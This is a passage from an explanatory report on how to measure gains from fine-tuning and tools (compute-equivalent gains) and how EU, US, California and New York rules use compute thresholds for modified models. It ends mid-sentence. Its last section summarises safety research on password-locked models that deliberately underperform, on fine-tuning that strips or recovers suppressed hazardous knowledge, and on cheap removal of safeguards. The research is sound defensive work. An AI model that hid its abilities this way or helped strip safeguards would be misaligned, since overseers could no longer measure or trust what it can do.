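Orca's training data came from stronger models. Training on the programming puzzles also used outside information, because the interpreter showed which solutions worked. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when they kept all the solutions, and to 38.2% when they used the interpreter to discard the wrong ones. Checking the solutions more than doubled the improvement, which is hard to explain if the fine-tuning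 only brought out a fixed ability.

Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of 10 to 30 occur when a tool performs the task, when a verifier selects from existing answers, and when a stronger model supplies new information. You can't tell from the size of the gain which of these happened.

A more general problem is that pretraining on ordinary text is an inefficient way to learn any one skill. Suppose a model was pretrained on a trillion tokens, of which one in 10,000, or 100 million, concerns some skill, and that its score depends only on how many such tokens it has seen. Seeing 20 times as many would take 20 trillion tokens of the same mixture in total. A developer could instead collect the missing 1.9 billion relevant tokens and fine-tune on those alone, using 0.19% of the original pretraining compute.

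That fine-tuning would have a CEG of 20, even though the model learned the whole improvement from the new data. It would also take 10,000 times less compute than more pretraining, simply because only one token in 10,000 of the ordinary mixture was relevant. For a skill that takes up one token in 30,000, the reduction in compute would be as large as Toolformer's. Ordinary text contains hardly any examples of a language model calling a calculator, so a reduction of that size can be explained without a hidden ability.

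This example is simplified, and real skills also draw on general knowledge that fine-tuning alone could not supply with little compute. But it shows that a model can learn something new from fine-tuning even when the CEG is high and the fine-tuning uses little compute. The CEG may be high only because further general pretraining is an inefficient way to improve that particular score.

### How the measure breaks down

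Google's Minerva is an extreme case. It is PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, mostly papers, cleaned in a way that preserved mathematical notation. Davidson and colleagues estimate the CEG on four benchmarks by fitting a line to PaLM's scores. They also estimate it with majority voting, in which the model generates many solutions to each problem and submits the most common answer.

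| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 5 | 12 |

PaLM's smallest version has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A gain of 1,200,000 on that model would be equivalent to pretraining with about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM. The fitted line has no data near that scale. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the scores don't grow in a straight line.

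On MATH and OCWCourses, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the CEG is above 67. On the other two benchmarks, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva fell slightly short of the largest PaLM, so the CEG is below about 9. Minerva benefited far more on the hard mathematics than on the easier questions, but the factor of 1,700 comes mostly from the extrapolation.

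If a high CEG at a low cost showed that a capability was latent, the same fine-tuning would have to have revealed a vast hidden ability on competition problems and very little on school problems. A likelier explanation is that larger versions of PaLM improved only slowly on MATH. Standard cleaning procedures often strip out the symbols and formatting that give mathematical text its meaning, so more ordinary pretraining may have supplied little of what the model needed. In that case, the high CEG would be a sign that the fine-tuning data contained something the pretraining data lacked. (Minerva's compute ratio, about 10%, is also too high for the usual argument from low cost.)

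The formula can also fail in the other direction. Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. The prompting helped more on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, than on any of the other seven benchmarks in the comparison. But the estimated CEG for Aqua was 0.05, which would mean that the prompting did as much harm as removing 95% of the pretraining. The estimate was this low because the baseline model with 175 billion parameters did worse than the one with 52 billion, which made the fitted line slope downwards.

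CEG has no meaningful value when no unenhanced model can do the task. Voyager, a system built around GPT-4 to play Minecraft, writes programs for actions in the game and saves them for later use. Another GPT-4 system controlled laboratory equipment and synthesised chemicals. A language model on its own can't do either, however long its pretraining, because it has no way to act. If no amount of pretraining that anyone has tried produces a skill, C′ is unknown, so CEG can't be calculated. These are among the cases where it is most plausible that fine-tuning or a tool created the capability.

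### Poor baselines and selected benchmarks

The CEG also depends heavily on how well the developer trained the baseline models. On a set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a CEG of about 9. But Google trained every version of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the largest. If Google had trained the largest version optimally, scaling would have helped more and the CEG would have been lower.

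Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models that they expected to be less undertrained. The CEGs were between 1.2 and 2, except on Aqua, where the estimate failed. Better training of the larger model may account for some of the drop, but the new benchmarks also involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where chain-of-thought prompting tends to help most. We can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

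The bias can be in the opposite direction for small models. Developers often train these on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run. Such a model has used more training compute than its score required, which makes C too large and the CEG too low, so a judge may underestimate a gain measured on a heavily trained 8-billion-parameter model.

The choice of benchmarks is another source of bias, because researchers have a reason to report the tests on which their method does best and to compare it with larger models when that makes it look good. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to compare, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest CEG. This is reasonable for finding the tightest lower bound, but it also favours pairs whose CEG is high by chance. They argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together,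 and that post-training can cheaply match a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining. But averaging estimates reduces random errors much more than it reduces errors that tend to run in the same direction. Their conclusion is safer as a claim about the gains from enhancements on favourable tasks than as a claim about typical gains across tasks.

### Gains that depend on scale

The CEG is defined at a particular amount of pretraining compute, C. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, so the same enhancement can have a different CEG at another scale. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could instead define the CEG as the factor by which an enhancement lets a developer reduce compute without losing performance. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

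They recommended controlled experiments with models from one family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks chosen in advance. Later studies have examined scale more systematically, mainly for pretraining methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses CEG to separate algorithmic advances that deliver their main benefit only at large compute from those that also help small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace the single number with a function, f(C). A new method using compute C / f(C) matches an old method using compute C, and f(C) can change as C grows.

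Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. Most of the other changes they tested, such as different activation functions and optimisers, gave gains of less than a factor of 2, and these gains appeared to be about the same at every scale tested.

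An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with compute, chiefly the switch to Transformers. That conclusion extrapolates from their small models to much larger ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the measured difference between 7.9 and 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

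Scale dependence may partly reflect what developers have chosen to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they might develop methods that get more out of small runs.

The experiments also show that gains don't simply multiply. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that combined post-training enhancements would show similar diminishing returns, but had too little data to check. Multiplying published CEGs for a tool, a prompting method and a fine-tuning recipe will probably overstate their combined effect.

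These results mean we can't assume that a CEG measured at 10^22 FLOP also holds for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. But they concern pretraining methods, so they don't show how Toolformer's gain would change with scale.

### From single benchmarks to a general scale

One way to avoid the flat baseline of a single test is to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. They then relate a model's capability, S, to its training compute, F:

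S = k × log F + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. Raising capability by ΔS is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(ΔS / k). Applying the same conversion to a rise in b gives effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Ho and colleagues use it to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold.

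The formula can estimate the gain from a large amount of post-training. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a capability of 1.77 on this scale, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has 2.51 when it uses a lot of computation per answer. With the average k of 0.168, the difference of 0.74 corresponds to a factor of about 80 in training compute. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three model families used for that average, so the factor could be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 500. All three families are versions of Meta's Llama, and OpenAI's models may have a different k. The estimate also includes the benefit of letting o3 reason for longer before it answers.

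A general capability scale is less useful for the narrow skills that fine-tuning often targets. Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark because they could get unrepresentative capability values. Even among general models, some of Anthropic's do better on programming, and worse on identifying locations from images, than their overall values predict. Fine-tuning could give a model a dangerous chemistry skill while barely changing its overall value. Ho and colleagues also assume that gains from better methods don't depend on the scale of training, since they lacked the data to test this.

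### Separating pretraining from what came after

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 tests post-training only if their pretraining was similar. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence on this in the form of figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this loss as a common measure of progress across developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss measures the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

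Loss is a poor measure of a finished model but a useful control, because if two models have about the same loss and different capabilities, the difference probably came from something after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, alongside scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
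|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than either model but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gain, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

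This is better evidence about the source of a gain than a CEG calculated from different model families. It shows that the gain came after pretraining, but not whether reinforcement learning gave o3 new abilities or made existing ones reliable. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and one that never solves it could have the same loss. The figures also can't support the argument that a capability was already present because fine-tuning took little compute, since they don't include the compute that OpenAI used to turn a model like GPT-4o into o3.

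The baseline for any CEG also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) use OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code, to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. To the extent that this comes from better methods and not more compute, a developer can reach a given score with less pretraining compute than before. C′ is then smaller when measured with current methods, so a gain equivalent to 20 times GPT-J's pretraining compute in 2023 would be equivalent to less today, even if the enhancement and the scores were the same.

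## Applying a legal compute fraction to a modified model

Regulators usually care more about who is responsible for a fine-tuned model than about where its abilities came from. When one company pretrains a model and another modifies it, someone must document the result, assess its risks and pay any fines. To divide these duties, the European Union sets the threshold for fine-tuning compute at one third of the original training compute. A US export rule of January 2025 used a quarter, while lawmakers in California and New York have mostly used fixed amounts.

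### The European test, step by step

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act mentions that others may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when they become providers. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address this, and a judge can apply them in four steps.

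1. Find out who made the change. The test applies only to downstream modifiers, meaning parties other than the original provider who are not acting on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own interface, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier, and control of the weights can be an important factor.
2. Ask whether the change is significant. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
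3. Compare the compute. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.
4. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, use a fixed amount instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

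The fixed amounts come from two other thresholds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its indicator that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

The legal test is whether the modification changes the model significantly, and the compute figure is only evidence of that. A company could use 40% of the original compute to train on more text of the same kind and change very little, while a short fine-tune could change a lot. When the question is whether a model is general-purpose at all, the guidelines explicitly allow for exceptions both above and below the compute threshold. They include no such statement for modifiers, although they do provide for case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, describing modifiers as becoming providers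 only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company below the threshold therefore has good reason to expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but it has no guarantee, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### An 8-billion-parameter model

An open model like the one in the earlier counting example, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is well above 10^23 and well below 10^25, so it is probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk. One third of its training compute, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is enough to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens.

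| Further training | FLOP | Share of the original | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 0.007% | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 6.7% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | 40% | Yes |

A fine-tune on a billion tokens is 5,000 times too small to reach the legal threshold, so disputes about what to count are unlikely to change the result. Even Minerva, whose fine-tuning used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining, would fall far short. Only a company that continues pretraining at very large scale, for example to adapt a model to a new group of languages, is likely to cross the threshold.

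The result changes if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took. The fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 690 billion tokens for this model, so a company that trained it on a trillion more would exceed the limit. The fixed limit is about seven times stricter here than a third of the original compute. It is typically stricter, because the fixed limits are based on a model that only just reached the threshold for its class. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, a third of the actual compute is ten times the fixed limit for its class. The guidelines allow a company to use the fixed limit only when it can't estimate the original compute. Here it can, because the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens.

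### What a new provider has to do

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model takes on duties only for the modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it must document what it changed, both for the authorities and for businesses that build the model into their products. It also needs a copyright compliance policy and must publish a summary of its training content, both covering only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU. A company that releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

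The original provider's duties don't disappear. As the law firm Slaughter and May points out, both companies may then have to comply.

The modifier has many more obligations if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The modifier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. It can contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its version lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, which might work if the modification made the model much narrower. Safeguards aren't grounds for removing the classification, even if the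 modifier argues that they make a highly capable model safe.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The compute fraction doesn't apply when the original developer trains its own model further. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could use half as much compute for reinforcement learning as it used for pretraining and would still legally have the same model. It would have to update its documentation and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. The fraction therefore determines when a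 second company takes on duties of its own, and isn't a general test of whether training has produced something new.

Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the 10^25 threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, and another company modifies it using 1.5 × 10^24 more. The compute behind the existing weights counts towards the cumulative total, so the modified model is above the threshold at 1.05 × 10^25. But the second company isn't a provider by the compute indicator, because it added only 17% of the original compute, and the first company never trained a model above 10^25. The guidelines don't make clear which company would have to notify the Commission. They also don't specify whether to add the shares together when several companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original compute.

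The Commission's draft of April 2025 proposed a lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, about 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it tenfold because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't consider representative of what the Act should cover. The draft threshold would also have lowered the limit for modifiers who have to use the fixed amount. A third of it is 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the 8-billion-parameter model reaches after about 70 billion tokens.

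### Why one third?

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether it will have new duties. The estimate takes a few minutes, while a thorough comparison of two models' abilities can take weeks and may be too expensive for a small firm. An authority can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, and it accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Its *General FAQ* also argues that the threshold is high enough to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models from excessive regulatory burden.

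The European Commission also favors a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed amount with less data. A fraction avoids this because the number of parameters affects both the original training compute and the modification compute, and so cancels.

However, the fraction depends on how long the original developer trained the model. Suppose two models have 8 billion parameters, but one was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A company then trains each on the same trillion tokens of medical text. The additional compute is 50% of the original for the first model and 6.7% for the second, so the company becomes a provider of only the first, even though it did the same work on both. The difference might be justified if longer training made a model harder to change, but the Commission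 doesn't argue this.

The Commission also cites no experiment showing that a model changes significantly at the one-third threshold. The guidelines refer to an "expectation" that this much training will change a model significantly, that it will have involved a lot of new data, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. It says the criterion is mainly forward-looking and may be revised.

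### Measuring the change directly

An alternative is to measure how much a modification changed the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could work. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

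Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores for four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the original and the modified model is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

A regulator would treat the modified model as new if d exceeded some threshold. This would help when several parties modify a model in turn, because the distances from successive modifications add up as long as no later modification reverses an earlier one's effect on a capability.

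The choice of distance affects which changes count as large. In an invented example with four capability scores, one fine-tune raises only one score, by 1.5, while another raises all four by 0.4. The differences sum to 1.5 for the narrow change and 1.6 for the broad one, so the broad change counts as slightly larger. If only the biggest single difference counts, the distances are 1.5 and 0.4, and the narrow change is almost four times as large. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the sum because it reflects changes in every capability.

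Their other method compares the models' answers to individual questions. It uses a statistic called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, taking into account the probability each gives every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.5, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a low κ suggests that the modification produced a different model.

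The two methods can give different results. A modified model may get as many questions right as the original at every level of difficulty, but not the same ones, so its profile stays the same while κ falls. Or it may answer every easy question exactly as before and improve sharply on the hardest, which changes its profile while κ stays high. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. However, a profile may barely change when a model improves at a few specific tasks, which is a serious weakness if one of those tasks is dangerous, such as designing a toxin. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also measuring a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave this for later work.

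Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute as one of several proxies for behavioural change, along with the cost of the modification, the amount and variety of data, and measures such as how far the weights moved. They do not think anyone can yet turn such a proxy into a threshold. The same amount of compute can have different effects depending on the fine-tuning method, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Some modifications that affect behaviour, such as storing the weights at lower precision, need no training.

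They therefore propose an experiment for each common type of modification. Researchers would systematically vary the compute, data and other settings across several models, measure how much each model's capability profile changed, and check whether the settings predict that change. If they do, a regulator could choose a compute threshold that corresponds to a given change in behaviour. They did not run this experiment, so their study does not support one third or any other fraction.

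Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered whether a provider could predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model. Similarly, under EU rules for high-risk AI systems, changes that the provider foresaw and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. To apply this idea to general-purpose models, a provider would need an upper bound on how much, say, a billion tokens of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that gives such a bound and are sceptical that one will appear soon. They note that in deep learning generally, there is no guarantee that anyone can anticipate the changes before seeing the new data.

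This is a problem for the Commission's reasoning about systemic risk. The Commission places new duties on modifiers above one third partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what they will do to the model. That suggests the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications well enough to cover them in its own risk assessment. But small modifications can have large effects on risk. If fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for less than 1% of the training cost, as Anthropic's 2023 policy assumed, a company could make an open model much more dangerous while using less than a thirtieth of the compute at the European threshold. The legal test would still cover this because it includes significant changes in systemic risk, but the compute indicator would give the wrong result.

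### The American 25%

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used a similar fraction to decide which model weights required an export licence. BIS argued that compute was a reasonable proxy for performance because research had found that models with the same architecture generally perform better with more compute, and because developers set a compute budget before training. It also expected that better measures might appear.

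The rule covered closed models, whose weights the developer has not published, if their pretraining and all later training took a total of 10^26 operations or more. BIS exempted open models. A closed model made by further training an open one was also exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a base figure, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the binding entry in the control list, 4E091, has 2.5 × 10^25.

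Law firms differ on what the 25% is a percentage of. The entry refers to 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", and it has both a Note 2 and a Technical Note 2. Note 2 concerns the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open model, using the most efficient published methods. Technical Note 2 explains which calculations count as operations.

The phrase is better read as referring to Note 2. It occurs in Note 1, immediately before Note 2, and the preamble consistently uses "Note 2" for the passage about the best open model. Technical Note 2 also can't supply a base on its own, because it explains how to count operations but not which model's operations to count. The wording is still loose, since Technical Note 2 is the passage that defines the term. On this reading, the 25% was a share of the compute needed to match the best open model in the world,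 whichever model the company had started from, whereas the European third is a share of the original model's training compute.

At the time, the choice of base made no practical difference. A quarter of the base is more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations only if the base is more than 10^26, and BIS knew of no open model that had taken that much, so the fixed amount applied. If an open model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, a company could add 2 × 10^25, keep the result closed and export it without a licence, although the total was above 10^26. If it added 3 × 10^25, the controls would apply, provided that the total also exceeded the compute needed to match the best open model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the limit was the general threshold of 10^26, which a company could reach only by training the model with almost 140 times its original compute.

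The rule treated training data from other models more strictly than the EU does. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it. This partly accounted for the hidden contribution of a teacher model. But the rule usually wouldn't have covered a short fine-tune, because the 10% was a share of all the model's training. Orca's fine-tuning on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4, for example, made up less than 3% of its total training compute.

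BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against it. BIS had by then tried to replace at least part of the rule. It submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

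The formal repeal seems to have come in November. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS has rescinded the rule and exempted US-headquartered firms in five countries from new restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the same exemption in a rule that took effect on 19 November, so that rule probably included the repeal. It mainly concerns advanced chips and remote access to them. Exporters of model weights will need to check whether entry 4E091 is still on the current control list.

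### Fixed and cumulative thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set fixed compute thresholds for both original and modified models. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning than that, the modified model would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over the harm it might cause.

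SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no separate compute threshold for modifications. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a small firm that briefly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't qualify. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

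New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, so a model could qualify with far less than 10^26 operations of its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it much closer to SB 53. Anyone applying the act should use the amended text.

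### One modification under four rules

Suppose an open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching the best open model would take the same amount. A company spends more than $10 million fine-tuning it with another 3.5 × 10^25 operations, 29% of the original amount, and does not release the new weights. The table applies each rule as written, including the two that are no longer in force or never took effect.

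| Rule | Line for this modification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 (one third of the original) | By the compute indicator, the company is not a provider |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 3 × 10^25 (25% of the compute to match the best open model) | Export controls apply to the new weights |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | The company is the developer of a new covered model |
| SB 53 | 10^26 in total | The result is a frontier model, but the company is probably not a frontier developer |

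The company did the same training in every row. The results differ because the lawmakers had different aims and divided responsibility between the original developer and the modifier differently. None of the compute tests depends on whether the base model could already do what the fine-tuned model does, so every entry in the table would stay the same whether the fine-tuning had only made an existing skill more reliable or had taught the model a new one.

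## Testing the criterion on models whose prior knowledge is known

For most fine-tuned models, nobody knows exactly what the base model had learned, so there is no way to check whether a small compute ratio led to the right conclusion. Researchers can get around this by controlling what a model knows before they fine-tune it, either by hiding a skill it has or by keeping the relevant text out of its pretraining. The compute criterion predicts that a short round of fine-tuning will restore a hidden skill but won't supply a missing one.

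### Skills that are present but hidden

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models on correct solutions without the password. In programming and mathematics, a few demonstrations, and often just one, restored most of the hidden performance. Restoring it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. When there were only a few demonstrations, they were repeated during training, and the model processed at most 1,024 in total, counting repeats. If a demonstration averages 1,000 tokens, that is about a million tokens, or 0.0001% of a pretraining run on a trillion tokens.

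This result doesn't confirm the criterion, even though the criterion predicts it. The result shows that a hidden skill can take very little fine-tuning to recover. The criterion is the converse, that a skill which took little fine-tuning must have been there already. That would be false if models could learn new skills with just as little fine-tuning, and only experiments on models that lack the skill can test it.

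### Knowledge filtered out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full text dataset and the others after removing documents about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about those areas and tested how much of the missing knowledge the models gained.

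Each model processed 550 billion tokens in pretraining, including a final stage of 50 billion with more scientific and instructional text. The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, so the compute ratio is

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%.

Half of the fine-tuning runs trained adapters, which lowers their ratio to about 0.04%. At these ratios, the filtered models relearned little, even after two passes through the papers.

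O'Brien and colleagues also trained the unfiltered model to suppress the same knowledge. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with this kind of safeguard. The architecture and the papers used for fine-tuning were the same, so the difference came from what was already in the weights.

The contrast was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered biology. The suppressed models quickly recovered their knowledge of that biology, while the filtered models gained none. Models can't learn a fact from text that doesn't contain it, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning revealed knowledge the suppressed models already had. Greenblatt and colleagues found similar evidence when they fine-tuned models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The fine-tuned models outperformed Llama 7B, and the extra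 accuracy is unlikely to have come from its solutions.

Test scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. On the original biology test, choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, training filtered models on deliberately false versions of the papers often raised their scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. Someone who saw only the higher scores could have concluded, probably wrongly, that fine-tuning had revealed or taught real knowledge.

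The filtered models lacked a body of facts but could still use such facts. Like the unfiltered model, they did well when a prompt included a passage containing the answer. The experiment therefore tests memorised knowledge. A model might learn a short procedure or a new answer format from far fewer tokens.

Removing examples of a behaviour from the pretraining text also doesn't guarantee that the model will lack it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They tentatively suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge.

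A model can also learn something from stray fragments alone. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

### Controlled pretraining at several model sizes

For this reason, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version of the token filter, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams.

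Rathi and Radford also measured how badly the models predicted medical text (their loss). The largest model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. As a comparison, they included a model in which they had suppressed medical knowledge after pretraining. They used a method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of a subject towards random values. At 1.8 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed was

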